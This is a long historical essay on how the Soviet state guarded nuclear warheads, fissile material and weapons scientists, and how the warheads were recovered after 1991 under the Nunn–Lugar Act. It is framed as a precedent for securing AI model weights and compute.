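# The Soviet Collapse and the Control of Nuclear Materials and Weapons Scientists, as a Precedent for AI

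## How the Soviet state controlled warheads, materials and scientists before 1991

The Soviet Union built the largest nuclear arsenal in the world and dissolved in December 1991. Its collapse raises the question of what happens to custody of a dangerous technology when the state responsible for it fails. Custody means knowing where a dangerous asset is, controlling who can reach it, and being able to detect and stop its removal. A state can fail without dissolving if it loses the money, authority or unity to enforce its own rules.

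The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, because advanced AI also depends on a few valuable assets that need guarding. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, so it could do harm even when its users mean none. The comparison with warheads and plutonium is an analogy, and most of the evidence comes from the nuclear side.

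### What a bomb needs, and how much of it there was

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. HEU is uranium with more than 20 percent of the isotope uranium-235, though weapons typically use about 90 percent. Plutonium forms in reactors, and chemical plants then separate it from the used fuel. HEU and separated plutonium are called "direct-use material" because either can go into a bomb without further enrichment or irradiation.

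For planning, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, assumes that one explosive device takes 25 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 8 kg of plutonium. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a review by the US Congress's auditors, cites these figures and adds that the US Department of Energy thought smaller amounts might be enough. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) reports that two outside experts, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, proposed in 1994 to cut the figures about eightfold, to 3 kg of HEU and 1 kg of plutonium.

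Getting the material for a nuclear bomb is harder than designing a crude one. The basic principle of a bomb has been public for decades, but making the material takes enrichment plants, or reactors and reprocessing plants, on a scale that few organisations other than states can afford. The National Academies' *Importance of Modern MPC&A Systems in Russia* (MPC&A stands for material protection, control and accounting) calls acquiring direct-use material a major technical barrier for any nation or group that wants a weapon. A thief who steals finished material avoids that barrier, and the object to steal is small. In a 1995 speech quoted by Stern (1996), President Clinton spoke of a lump of plutonium the size of a soda can. Ordinary power-station fuel is less of a worry because fresh fuel needs more enrichment and spent fuel is dangerously radioactive to handle. Direct-use material also outlasts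 the government that made it, since plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years.

Figures for the Soviet Union's nuclear holdings are estimates. The table includes some from Norris's *The Soviet Nuclear Archipelago* (1992), a survey of the weapons complex from just after the break-up.

| Source | Warheads | HEU (tonnes) | Plutonium (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norris | 27,000 operational, perhaps 30,000 or more in all | well over 500 | 120, for weapons |
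| De Andreis and Calogero | 32,000 in mid-1993 | 700 to 1,000 | 170 weapon-grade, 25 civilian |
| GAO | not covered | about 1,200 | 200 |
| National Academies (Russia only) | not covered | 1,200 | 150 |

The figures in the warhead column differ partly because they count different things. The figure of 32,000 includes some 17,000 warheads in storage or awaiting disassembly, while 27,000 covers only operational ones. The spread in the uranium column is more troubling, because the 500-tonne difference between 700 and 1,200 tonnes is enough for 20,000 bombs at 25 kg each.

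According to the National Academies, about half of Russia's nuclear material was inside weapons. The rest existed as metal, oxide, solution and scrap. GAO estimated that the material outside weapons was held at 80 to 100 sites across the former Soviet Union, and an Energy Department official told its auditors that there might be 35 more.

### Warheads

Two organisations with separate chains of command handled a Soviet nuclear weapon. One looked after the warhead and the other commanded the unit that would fire it. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who had interviewed many of his Soviet counterparts, put this division first among five main safeguards. As Blair, in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R.* (1992), describes them, the other four worked like this:

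- The military kept tactical warheads, the smaller ones meant for battlefield use, away from the units that would deliver them.
- Elaborate reporting links let higher commanders monitor the units below them.
- Electronic systems let those commanders quickly disable a missile launcher or a subordinate command post.
- Blocking devices on the weapons physically impeded anyone who tried to use them without authority.

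A corps of elite volunteers who answered directly to the Defence Ministry had custody of stored warheads. De Andreis and Calogero identify them as the technical troops of the ministry's 12th Directorate, who also provided security when warheads moved. Long-range missiles on alert already carried their warheads, so blocking devices took the place of custodians there. The general staff held the unlock codes and was to release them to the firing units only at the direction of the Defence Minister, who took direction from the President.

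A missile crew would therefore have been unable to launch on its own. According to Blair, as quoted by De Andreis and Calogero, launching an intercontinental missile required a 12-digit key from the top leadership, and a crew that entered its codes wrongly three times was locked out. The procedure required at least three people at every launch control centre, and any one of them could hold it up by refusing. The leadership also put checks on itself. From the early 1980s, the President, the Defence Minister and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase for sending part of the permission code.

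Engineers of nuclear command systems distinguish negative control, which prevents unauthorised use, from positive control, which ensures use when ordered. The two conflict, because every lock also slows a legitimate launch. De Andreis and Calogero judge that the centralised and suspicious Soviet leadership leaned towards negative control and generally kept its forces at a lower level of alert than the Americans did. Blair rated Soviet safeguards as stricter than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States.

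Warheads were also easier to account for because they are discrete objects. Norris writes that each warhead, bomb and artillery shell had a serial number, so a full inventory was possible at least in principle. Each stored weapon reportedly sat on a sensor that would sound an alarm and signal central command if anyone moved it improperly.

Much of this information comes from Soviet officers, officials and newspapers, who had good reason to be reassuring in 1991, and accounts conflict on whether the older tactical weapons had reliable locks. The military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* claimed in December 1991 that all tactical weapons had locks. The Russian analyst A. A. Pikayev, whom De Andreis and Calogero cite, wrote that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical devices or none. These were also the most portable and most scattered weapons. Norris counted some 15,000 tactical warheads.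 Blair refers to deployments in about ten of the Soviet republics, while De Andreis and Calogero think all fifteen had some.

### Materials

Nuclear material outside weapons had no equivalent of the coded lock. Much of it sat in containers that one or two people could carry, fairly safely because the material was not very radioactive. Its protection depended mostly on conditions in Soviet society. Orlov (1997), in *Preventing the Threat of Nuclear Terrorism*, lists sealed borders, domestic political stability and total control over staff among the guarantees. Russian officials gave GAO a similar list and added that the country had no black market in nuclear materials.

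The secret police were involved in the Soviet nuclear programme from the beginning. Lavrenti Beria, who ran the NKVD, chaired the committee that directed the programme in its early years. According to the CIA, security service generals took key management posts at the institutes and plants. The NKVD's successor, the KGB, screened nuclear workers and kept them under heavy surveillance. Facilities generally followed a three-person rule, under which nobody could handle material unless two staff members and at least one person from the security services were present.

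The Soviet state backed its rules with fear. U.S. Embassy Moscow's *Overview of Nuclear Material Protection, Control and Accounting in Russia* (1994), a secret cable since declassified, reports that scientists in the nuclear cities were only then beginning to name colleagues who had disappeared, sometimes with their entire families. According to the cable, the threat was so constant that the security forces saw no need for technical measures against theft by individual workers.

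The designers of the Soviet system assumed that the main danger was the United States and its allies, who might steal secrets or sabotage a plant. Bukharin and Hunt likewise argue that the Soviet authorities worried only about espionage, because nobody had a financial motive to divert material. Today's security planners worry a good deal about insiders, people with authorised access who steal, leak or help others to do so. The Soviet authorities dealt with insiders by watching and frightening them, and put far less effort into measuring the material they handled.

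Three separate groups of technicians worked at the plutonium reactors at Tomsk-7 and Krasnoyarsk-26. One loaded and unloaded the fuel, another ran the reactors, and the third processed the irradiated fuel. Managers withheld the information each group would have needed to calculate the expected plutonium yield. Only the security service had all the figures, so it could compare the expected yield with the amount the third group recovered. U.S. Embassy Moscow regarded this as a real layer of protection with no general counterpart in the West. However, because only the security service could perform the check, its value depended on that service staying competent and honest.

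The ordinary method is material accounting, in which an operator measures and records nuclear material so that a loss shows up as a gap between the records and the stock. For a given area and period, the operator adds what came in to the opening stock, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with the measured closing stock. The difference should be close to zero, within measurement error, and a persistent shortfall may mean slow theft.

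Soviet plants kept paper accounts to track production against quotas. They used standard estimates of how much material stuck in pipes and equipment, whereas a modern operator would measure the actual loss. If a hypothetical plant processed 1,000 kg of HEU a year and wrote off 3 percent as a standard loss when the true loss was 1 percent, it would accumulate 20 kg a year that did not appear in its accounts. After fifteen months, this surplus would reach 25 kg, the IAEA's figure for a bomb. Managers had a reason to let such surpluses build up, because a private reserve could cover a shortfall against the next year's quota. Russian nuclear officials told American colleagues that every manager kept such a reserve, according to a visitor's account in De Andreis and Calogero.

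A Russian laboratory official told GAO that the Soviet Union did not conduct comprehensive physical inventories at its nuclear facilities. When GAO auditors visited an institute at Obninsk in 1995, its staff were still counting the 70,000 to 80,000 small fuel discs at a single reactor and could not give an exact number. American laboratory officials told GAO that the Soviet system did account for material, though not completely, promptly or accurately, and the Energy Department compared some Soviet practices to those of the early American programme. A member of a European delegation that had surveyed six Russian organisations went further, probably too far, telling the American embassy that his group had concluded no system of nuclear accounting existed.

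Outsiders had little chance to force improvements. As a declared nuclear-weapon state, the Soviet Union was exempt from mandatory IAEA inspection, and most of its facilities never had to meet the agency's accounting standards. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union*, a 1994 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, adds that none of the Soviet republics had an independent nuclear regulator until early 1992.

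Russian security experts answered such criticism by saying that their system had worked essentially without a flaw for more than 40 years. The claim is hard to test, because staff at a plant that never takes a full inventory cannot know that nothing is missing. It is plausible for the time, though, because a worker who stole a few discs in 1975 would have had no buyer, no way across the border and good reason to expect ruin for the whole family.

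### Scientists

The Soviet state controlled nuclear expertise by controlling the people who had it. How many there were depends on what counts as expertise. Norris reports a CIA estimate that 900,000 people, soldiers included, had clearance to work with nuclear weapons in some way. About 2,000 of them knew weapon design in detail, and another 3,000 to 5,000 had worked in uranium enrichment or plutonium production. In 1992 Robert Gallucci, then a senior State Department official, said that probably no more than 100 to 200 people could direct a weapons programme from design to deployment.

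The most sensitive work went on in ten closed cities, fenced towns built around weapons laboratories and plants and left off public maps. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) notes that official documents omitted such places too. The cities had post-box names taken from open cities some distance away. Arzamas-16, founded in 1946, was the first weapons design laboratory, and Chelyabinsk-70, founded in 1955, was the second. Estimates of the ten cities' combined population range from about 706,000, in a list a Japanese newspaper published in 1991, to the American embassy's figure of almost a million. For decades the ministry in charge had the uninformative name of Medium Machine-Building. Its Russian successor from 1992 was the Ministry of Atomic Energy, or Minatom.

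The fences around the closed cities kept strangers out and residents in. Very few residents could travel within Russia and fewer could go abroad, and when one member of a family got permission, the others had to stay behind. U.S. Embassy Moscow heard from people under 40 who had been born in a closed city and had never left it until a few years earlier. Each city had its own farms, schools, shops and hospitals inside the perimeter, which reduced the need for contact with the outside. Most delivery drivers unloaded at the boundary or handed their trucks to drivers who worked only within the city.

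In exchange, the residents lived well by Soviet standards. The National Academies describe the managers, workers and guards of the weapons complex as well paid and well respected, and say their loyalty was seldom in question. De Andreis and Calogero also describe an above-average standard of living, but add that the towns depended totally on generous subsidies from the central government. Because the central state both confined these people and supported them, an end to the subsidies would leave them with fewer reasons to stay just as the police lost the means to hold them.

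### Locks and police

Serial numbers and coded locks gave warheads some protection that would not immediately disappear if the government fell or stopped paying guards. American officials told GAO in the mid-1990s that they thought controls over weapons held by the Defence Ministry were relatively better than controls over nuclear material outside weapons, although GAO did not itself examine the weapons.

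Strict central control over the weapons survived the attempted coup of August 1991, but Blair argued that no command system could cope with a full civil war, and that the locks could only delay a determined group. If the military fell apart and did not recover fairly quickly, someone could obtain a usable weapon, perhaps with help from the units guarding it. Harvard researchers had made a related objection in November 1991. They did not find it credible that Soviet engineers, across dozens of weapon types and half a century, had designed their safeguards with revolution and secession in mind.

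Nuclear materials and scientists were much less securely controlled than warheads. Without closed borders, informers and reliable salaries, only a fence, a guard and a handwritten ledger protected a container of uranium oxide, and even less restrained a physicist. If the Soviet state broke down but its army held together, the early losses were more likely to be small amounts of material that insiders could carry out, and experts who could leave or sell what they knew.

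## 1991 to 1996: the Nunn–Lugar Act and the return of the warheads to Russia

### The August coup

Soviet control over nuclear weapons faced its hardest test four months before the state dissolved. On 18 August 1991, KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov, Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov and their allies confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday villa at Foros in Crimea. A treaty to decentralise the union was due to be signed two days later (National Security Archive, 2011). On the morning of 19 August, the plotters announced on state television that Gorbachev was ill and that an emergency committee was taking over.

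Gorbachev had his nuclear briefcase with him, a portable terminal code-named Cheget. Nine General Staff officers took turns minding it. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates parts of a book by Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeniy Lisov, two Russian prosecutors who later gathered testimony about what happened to it. At 4:32 p.m. the three officers on duty, in a guesthouse about 100 metres from the president, lost every line except a radio telephone. The nearest government exchange told them only that there was a breakdown. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, then told the senior officer that the lines were supposed to be dead and would stay dead for 24 hours.

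In Moscow, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev commanded the unit that connected the president to the nuclear forces. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* reports that he heard about the fault half an hour later, asked someone to look into it and went home as usual. The next morning a duty officer blamed a rockslide near Foros, but Boldyrev had already heard about the emergency committee on the radio and drew his own conclusions. His superiors ordered him to recall the briefcase, and that evening its minders flew to Moscow on Gorbachev's plane with the terminal's memory erased. Gorbachev regained his connection only when he returned to the capital early on 22 August, after more than three days with no part in nuclear command.

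Accounts differ on whether anyone else could have launched in the meantime. Boldyrev testified that the whole command system for the strategic forces stopped working without the president's terminal. Stepankov concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB had control all along and did not need the briefcase. Yuri Maslyukov, who had supervised the Soviet defence industry, likewise said that the General Staff could order a retaliatory strike without the president.

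These accounts are easier to reconcile once one distinguishes between two sets of codes. The briefcases sent the codes that authorised a strike, while the General Staff held the enabling codes that unlocked the missiles. When the plotters cut off Gorbachev, they broke the normal procedure for ordering a strike, but officers in Moscow still had the means to carry one out.

Those officers' actions are less certain. Tsypkin reports that the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted the coup would succeed, and that well-informed sources say the three agreed to keep the plotters from sending commands to the nuclear forces. Operators in Moscow switched off the two remaining briefcases. There is no evidence that anyone gave a briefcase to Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters had put in Gorbachev's place and who was drunk for much of the coup.

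General Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes so that all three briefcases were useless. De Andreis and Calogero raise the possibility that he had access to all three for a day or two, which the Soviet leadership had split the authority three ways to prevent. His loyalties are also in dispute. Tsypkin counts him among the coup's supporters, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) withdrew its own statement that he was one, and Gorbachev vouched for him afterwards.

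Blair found that the system, "though compromised and degraded", still prevented unauthorised use throughout the coup. The Russian testimony supports this, but also suggests that the system held partly because a few commanders chose not to help. Tsypkin thinks the weakness was political. The KGB ran the president's telephone lines and could cut them at will, and the officers responsible for the briefcase went along with it out of a habit formed over decades of fear.

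Sam Nunn, the Georgia Democrat who chaired the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, flew to Moscow soon after the coup and met Gorbachev. Nunn later recalled asking him whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons throughout the coup. Gorbachev said yes, but Nunn was not convinced. The prosecutors' evidence supports Nunn's doubts, since Gorbachev's terminal was disconnected or erased for the entire coup.

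### Alarm and scepticism in the autumn of 1991

In November 1991, Carter, Miller and colleagues (1991) at Harvard explained in *Soviet Nuclear Fission* why they thought Soviet safeguards were unready for revolution or secession. They accepted that Soviet designers had planned for madness, terrorism and perhaps a small mutiny. But the locks and procedures depended on guards, officers and technicians, who belonged to a society that was disintegrating. The researchers thought even a complete description of the safeguards could only hint at how they would perform under severe stress. The U.S. Department of Defense quotes Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, as calling the problem "brand-new to history".

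On 15 December 1991, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney said in a television interview that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 percent of them, as many as 250 could still get away. He seems to have been calculating what a 1 percent failure would mean, not predicting one, and he gave no reason for thinking that 1 percent was the right figure. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) nevertheless treats his statement as a prediction that failed.

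Other American analysts thought the alarm was overdone. Kramer (1991), in *Warheads and Soviet Chaos*, put the chance of separatists ever capturing a nuclear weapon at "virtually zero". Tactical warheads normally sat in separate, guarded stores, and Soviet troops had begun moving them out of the most turbulent republics in the spring of 1990. Azerbaijani nationalists had reportedly attacked a depot near Baku in January 1990, but if they did, the guards easily drove them off. Kramer also argued that the coup had made a launch less likely, because the launch procedure was so intricate that any disruption made the weapons harder to use.

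Kramer also had a political complaint, that Soviet officials had scoffed at Western fears until they saw how useful those fears were. Yazov and the commander of the missile forces cited the danger of loose warheads as a reason not to let the republics leave. Gorbachev warned that without Western aid the nuclear arsenal could fall into chaos. His adviser Yevgeny Primakov and the economist Grigory Yavlinsky made much the same case for large subsidies.

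Spring (1991), in *Who Controls the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal?*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, made a similar complaint about Western leaders. He thought President George H. W. Bush and German Chancellor Helmut Kohl were using nuclear fears to justify propping up a central Soviet government whose end America should welcome. He called the risk of an unauthorised launch slight, because a republic that wanted the missiles on its territory would first have to overpower the Soviet soldiers guarding them and then spend a long time cracking the codes. He recommended that Washington encourage Gorbachev to hand the arsenal to Russia and press the other republics to give up theirs.

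The sceptics came closer to predicting what happened to the warheads. But they assumed that the guards would stay at their posts and obey orders, which the Harvard group had declined to assume. Nobody could be sure of that in September 1991, three weeks after the Defence Minister had helped to arrest the president. Gorbachev's interest in Western money does not show that his warning was false. Both sceptics also expected the non-Russian republics to give up their weapons fairly readily. Kramer wrote that Ukrainian officials had no intention of claiming the weapons on their soil, but Ukraine took almost five years to give up the last of them.

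### How the law passed

Nunn's first attempt to address the problem failed. In the autumn of 1991 he and Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed letting the President move $1 billion from the defence budget into Soviet aid, to dismantle weapons and provide humanitarian relief. But the American economy was in recession, foreign aid was unpopular, and the White House showed little enthusiasm. The two men shelved the plan in mid-November.

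The Harvard study helped to revive it. On 19 November Carter briefed Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana, on the study's findings. Two days later Nunn and Lugar invited a larger group of senators from both parties to breakfast, where Carter briefed them too. The two senators then drafted a narrower bill that concentrated on destroying weapons and left food and medicine to a separate measure. With 24 co-sponsors, they offered it as an amendment to a bill on a different subject, the transfer of tanks and artillery among NATO allies under a new treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

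*Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), the Congressional Record's account of the 25 November debate, shows how the sponsors got round the objection to foreign aid. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who had voted against most foreign aid for years, said he did not regard the amendment as aid. Nunn agreed and called it a matter of direct American security. Paul Sarbanes of Maryland argued that if the weapons survived, the United States might have to spend far more on its own defence.

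Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska said that Soviet scientists, led by a deputy minister of atomic energy, had visited and made a compelling case for technical and financial help. Senator David Boren of Oklahoma said the intelligence agencies had given significant warnings about Soviet instability and the spread of weapons.

The White House had still not taken a position. Nunn said he had sent copies of the amendment to every relevant department and had heard neither opposition nor support. Bob Dole, the Republican leader, explained that Bush was "getting a little tender from being beaten up" for helping people overseas. Dole backed the amendment anyway and asked Democrats not to attack the President later for spending the money.

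The Senate passed the Nunn–Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* and Voteview's roll-call entry, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274*, both give that count, although Voteview mislabels the vote as the ratification of a treaty. The Senate did ratify the conventional forces treaty the same day, by 90 to 4. Hours after the Nunn–Lugar vote, it also approved a separate $200 million airlift of food and medicine by 87 to 7.

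The Senate's version allowed up to $500 million for weapons work, about one-sixth of 1 percent of the defence budget. The final text, which Congress agreed on 27 November and Bush signed on 12 December, allowed $400 million. In the U.S. Congress' *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991* (1991), the legislators named three dangers:

- The weapons might end up divided among the Soviet successor states in a way that threatened safety or international stability.
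- Someone might seize, steal, sell or use a weapon or its components.
- Weapons, components or know-how might leave the former Soviet territory and help other countries to arm.

Congress provided no new money, so the Pentagon had to take the $400 million from its existing operations and maintenance funds or its working capital accounts. It could not take anything essential to military readiness. Before any country received help, the President had to certify that it was committed to six things, including investing its own resources in dismantlement, keeping the fissile parts of old warheads out of new ones, helping Americans verify the destruction, and respecting human rights. The Pentagon also had to give Congress 15 days' notice before committing funds, and to use American technology and technicians where feasible. Such terms made the bill easier to vote for but slowed spending.

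### The tactical warheads

The Soviet army had started bringing its tactical nuclear weapons home before the Nunn–Lugar Act. De Andreis and Calogero report that it withdrew some 3,000 warheads from Eastern Europe, from Hungary in mid-1989 and finally from eastern Germany in August 1991. It also seems to have emptied its stores in Armenia and Azerbaijan well before the coup, because the two peoples were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh. The dates for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are less clear. Kramer writes that the removals began in the spring of 1990, while De Andreis and Calogero place them just after the coup, when the three countries became independent. After these withdrawals, tactical weapons remained in ten Soviet republics.

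On 27 September 1991, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships. He presented this as a unilateral step and invited Gorbachev to respond. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) reports that Bush rang Gorbachev shortly before the announcement, and that Gorbachev rang back on 5 October with matching cuts. Gorbachev also promised to move the nuclear warheads of anti-aircraft missiles to central bases. Both presidents also lowered the readiness of their long-range forces. According to Blair, they took all their bombers and about 500 land-based missiles on each side off alert.

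Blair thought the most important effect of the two announcements was to get Soviet warheads out of places where Moscow might lose them, though neither president publicly gave this as the purpose. The announcements covered more than half of the active Soviet weapons, and they gave the Soviet military a reason to collect warheads from the republics without anyone having to admit that the union was failing. Because neither president waited for a treaty, the work could start at once.

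The Soviet Union broke up before it had finished moving its tactical nuclear weapons to Russia. On 21 December 1991, at Almaty in Kazakhstan, eleven republics joined in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association meant to take over some of the union's functions. The leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed there to let all the tactical weapons on their territory go to Russia by 1 July 1992. By March 1992 only Ukraine still had any, and about half of its stock had left.

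Ukraine's government then halted the shipments, complaining that it had no assurance Russia would store the weapons safely and dismantle them. It relented in mid-April under strong pressure, especially from US Secretary of State James Baker. The last tactical warheads crossed into Russia in early May, almost two months before the deadline. Ukraine alone had sent 2,000 to 3,000 of them.

Thousands of small, portable weapons had travelled across a disintegrating country, and Blair found no report of any loss of control. American money can have contributed little, because the US and Ukrainian governments did not sign their first agreements under the Nunn–Lugar Act until October 1993, seventeen months after the last tactical warhead had left Ukraine. The removal succeeded because the Soviet custodial troops were still a working organisation under a single command, and because the Russian and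 American governments both wanted the weapons returned to Russia.

Once the warheads were in Russia, progress slowed. By 1994, according to the Pentagon, Russia's nuclear forces were spread over more than 100 sites, compared with about a dozen in the United States. When the Russian army invaded the breakaway republic of Chechnya that December, it ran the operation from Mozdok, a nearby town with a base for nuclear bombers.

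### The strategic warheads

Long-range, or strategic, weapons were harder to move because most of them were mounted on working missiles in silos. The US and Soviet governments had agreed to cut these weapons when they signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. The Soviet Union then dissolved, leaving strategic weapons in three new states besides Russia.

| | Strategic warheads at the break-up | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Last warhead left |
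|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | more than 1,900 | December 1994 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | about 1,410 | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Belarus | 81 | July 1993 | November 1996 |

The total comes to about 3,400, close to the 3,429 that the CIA listed in a secret count of September 1991, which Blanton and Savranskaya published after its declassification. Figures based on START are several hundred lower because the treaty's counting rules credited each bomber with fewer weapons than it could carry. On paper, Ukraine and Kazakhstan were the third- and fourth-largest nuclear powers, each with more warheads than Britain, France and China combined.

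None of the three governments could fire these weapons, because the General Staff in Moscow kept the unlock codes. The three leaders asked for a key of their own but did not get one. Instead, Russian President Boris Yeltsin promised to obtain their consent before any launch, and engineers installed a special communications line between his office and theirs. No technical barrier prevented Yeltsin from launching without their consent.

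Stopping a launch was easier than ordering one. De Andreis and Calogero observe that a government could block a silo by parking a truck on its lid. Ukraine's defence ministry took over the pay and promotion of the missile troops and required them to swear allegiance to Ukraine, which about two-thirds reportedly did. By late 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk could apparently also cut communications at Vinnitsa, the headquarters of the 43rd Rocket Army, through which Moscow's orders to the Ukrainian missile fields normally passed. Blair called this a primitive physical veto and added that Moscow could bypass Vinnitsa in an emergency.

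Russia also considered ways to block the use of the missiles outside its borders. In January 1992 Yeltsin told Baker that Russia might quietly disable them by swapping a minor component during routine maintenance. Blanton and Savranskaya, who published the American record of the conversation, do not say whether Russian technicians ever did this.

Turning physical possession into a working deterrent against Russia would have been difficult. De Andreis and Calogero went through Ukraine's options:

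- SS-24 missiles were built in Ukraine and ran on solid fuel, so Ukrainians could maintain them. But they could not hit anything closer than about 2,000 km, and their blocking devices were Russian.
- SS-19s could reach nearer targets and had largely Ukrainian blocking devices. But they came from Russian factories and ran on a toxic, volatile liquid fuel, and Ukraine could not maintain them properly.
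- Cruise missiles for bombers had weaker locks, but someone had already stripped out their targeting data.

Retargeting any of these weapons would have required satellite mapping data that Ukraine did not have. The warheads were also ageing. Vitaly Kataev, a Russian arms-industry official, wrote in 1994 that they had a permitted service life of 12 years, that some of Ukraine's were close to the limit, and that Ukraine would eventually pay Russia to take them away. Kataev was advising the Russian side, so his claims deserve some caution. De Andreis and Calogero considered it more practical for Ukraine to build simpler bombs of its own, since it had nuclear material, experts and a missile industry.

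### Ukraine's bargain

Ukraine had promised in December 1991 to be free of nuclear weapons by the end of 1994. On 23 May 1992, in Lisbon, the four post-Soviet nuclear states and the United States signed a protocol that made all five parties to START. The protocol also committed Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In separate letters, their leaders promised to remove every nuclear weapon within the seven years that START allowed. The Russian parliament then voted not to bring START into force until all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Ukraine could hold up START by delaying its own accession.

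Ukraine waited for two and a half years. Many Ukrainians feared that Russia did not accept their independence or their borders. Russia disputed the status of Crimea, the two governments were quarrelling over the Black Sea Fleet, and Ukraine depended on Russia for oil and reactor fuel. When the Ukrainian parliament, the Rada, approved START in November 1993, it attached 13 conditions. It repudiated the pledge of prompt accession, offered to eliminate only 36 percent of the missiles and bombers and 42 percent of the warheads, and asked for security guarantees, economic help and payment for the uranium and plutonium in the weapons.

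Belarus and Kazakhstan were less trouble. Belarus had few weapons, all on mobile launchers that could be driven away, and most of its politicians wanted closer ties with Moscow. Kazakhstan wanted American investment in its oil industry. President Bill Clinton doubled Kazakhstan's $85 million in dismantlement aid as soon as the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

American policy towards Ukraine changed in the second half of 1993. Until then Washington had made aid conditional on disarmament, but officials realized that this was not working and that aid might be a better inducement if it came first. Meanwhile, direct talks between Russia and Ukraine broke down in September, Pifer recounts in *The Trilateral Process*, and American diplomats joined as a third party.

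The three presidents signed a joint statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia for elimination. In return it would receive security assurances, American help with dismantling the missiles, silos and bombers, and compensation for the uranium, worth an estimated $1 billion and paid mostly as fuel for its power stations. Ukraine insisted that the fuel arrive as fast as the warheads left. By the autumn four trains had carried 360 warheads to Russia, and Russia had delivered 100 tonnes of reactor fuel, for which the United States had advanced it $60 million. The deal probably held mainly because neither side had to trust the other for more than one shipment at a time.

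The Rada dropped its conditions in February by 260 votes to 3, and in November it approved accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 301 to 8. On 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest, Ukraine joined the treaty and START came into force. The United States, Russia and Britain also gave Ukraine security assurances there, in the Budapest Memorandum.

These assurances were weaker than the guarantees the Rada had asked for, and they committed nobody to defend Ukraine. De Andreis and Calogero noted within months that the texts added nothing to what the Non-Proliferation Treaty already offered non-nuclear states and what European governments had promised one another in earlier agreements. Russia broke the assurances when it annexed Crimea and went to war in the Donbas region in 2014, and again with its full-scale invasion in 2022.

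Many Ukrainians now regret the decision to disarm. The National Security Archive (2019) argues that they overlook the diplomatic, financial and environmental problems that keeping the weapons would have caused in the 1990s. Those problems were real, and the technical obstacles also support this argument. Even so, after what happened to Ukraine, any government asked to surrender a dangerous asset during a break-up would have good reason to demand firmer terms.

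The last warhead left Ukraine by 1 June 1996. On 4 June the American, Russian and Ukrainian defence ministers planted sunflowers at a destroyed missile silo near Pervomaysk. Belarus finished returning its warheads in November, almost five years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### What the American money bought

Nunn–Lugar money mattered more for the strategic weapons than for the tactical ones. In Ukraine it paid for the dismantling of missiles, silos and bombers, and helped Russia turn uranium from the warheads into fuel for Ukrainian reactors. In Russia some of the early money bought armoured blankets and safer rail cars for warheads in transit. Blair expected most of the Russian share to support a storehouse for plutonium from dismantled weapons, because a shortage of storage was leaving warheads in a queue where someone might steal them.

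Some of the spending was small. A memorandum of October 1996, among the papers that Blanton and Savranskaya published, allots $5,000 for the destruction of one SS-19 missile and its silo at Khmelnitsky in Ukraine. The money covered lunch at $15 a head, dinner at $30 a head, and mementos. William Perry, who oversaw much of the programme as Defense Secretary, said it had bought more security per dollar than any weapons system ever built. He was not a neutral judge, and how much the programmes caused the good outcome is still disputed.

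The recipients had mixed feelings about the aid. In March 1992 Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, warned Yeltsin in a letter that the Americans wanted a complete inventory of Russian nuclear weapons in order to bring the weapons under US control. He suggested approaching the Europeans instead. But he conceded that some agreements with the Americans could benefit both sides, particularly agreements to limit the environmental damage from destroying weapons.

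### The "suitcase bombs"

In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a retired general who had briefly run Yeltsin's Security Council the year before, said that Russia had lost track of some of its smallest nuclear weapons, which he described as suitcase-sized bombs that one person could carry and set off. In May he told visiting members of the US Congress that 84 of 132 were missing. In September he said on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that more than 100 of about 250 were missing.

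There were reasons to take Lebed seriously. He had held a post from which he could order an inventory, and he said he had ordered one. Alexei Yablokov, a former environmental adviser to Yeltsin, said that Soviet engineers had built such devices for the KGB in the 1970s. If so, the devices might never have appeared in the Defence Ministry's records. Russian officials weakened their own case by contradicting one another, since some said that all such weapons were safe and others said that none had ever existed.

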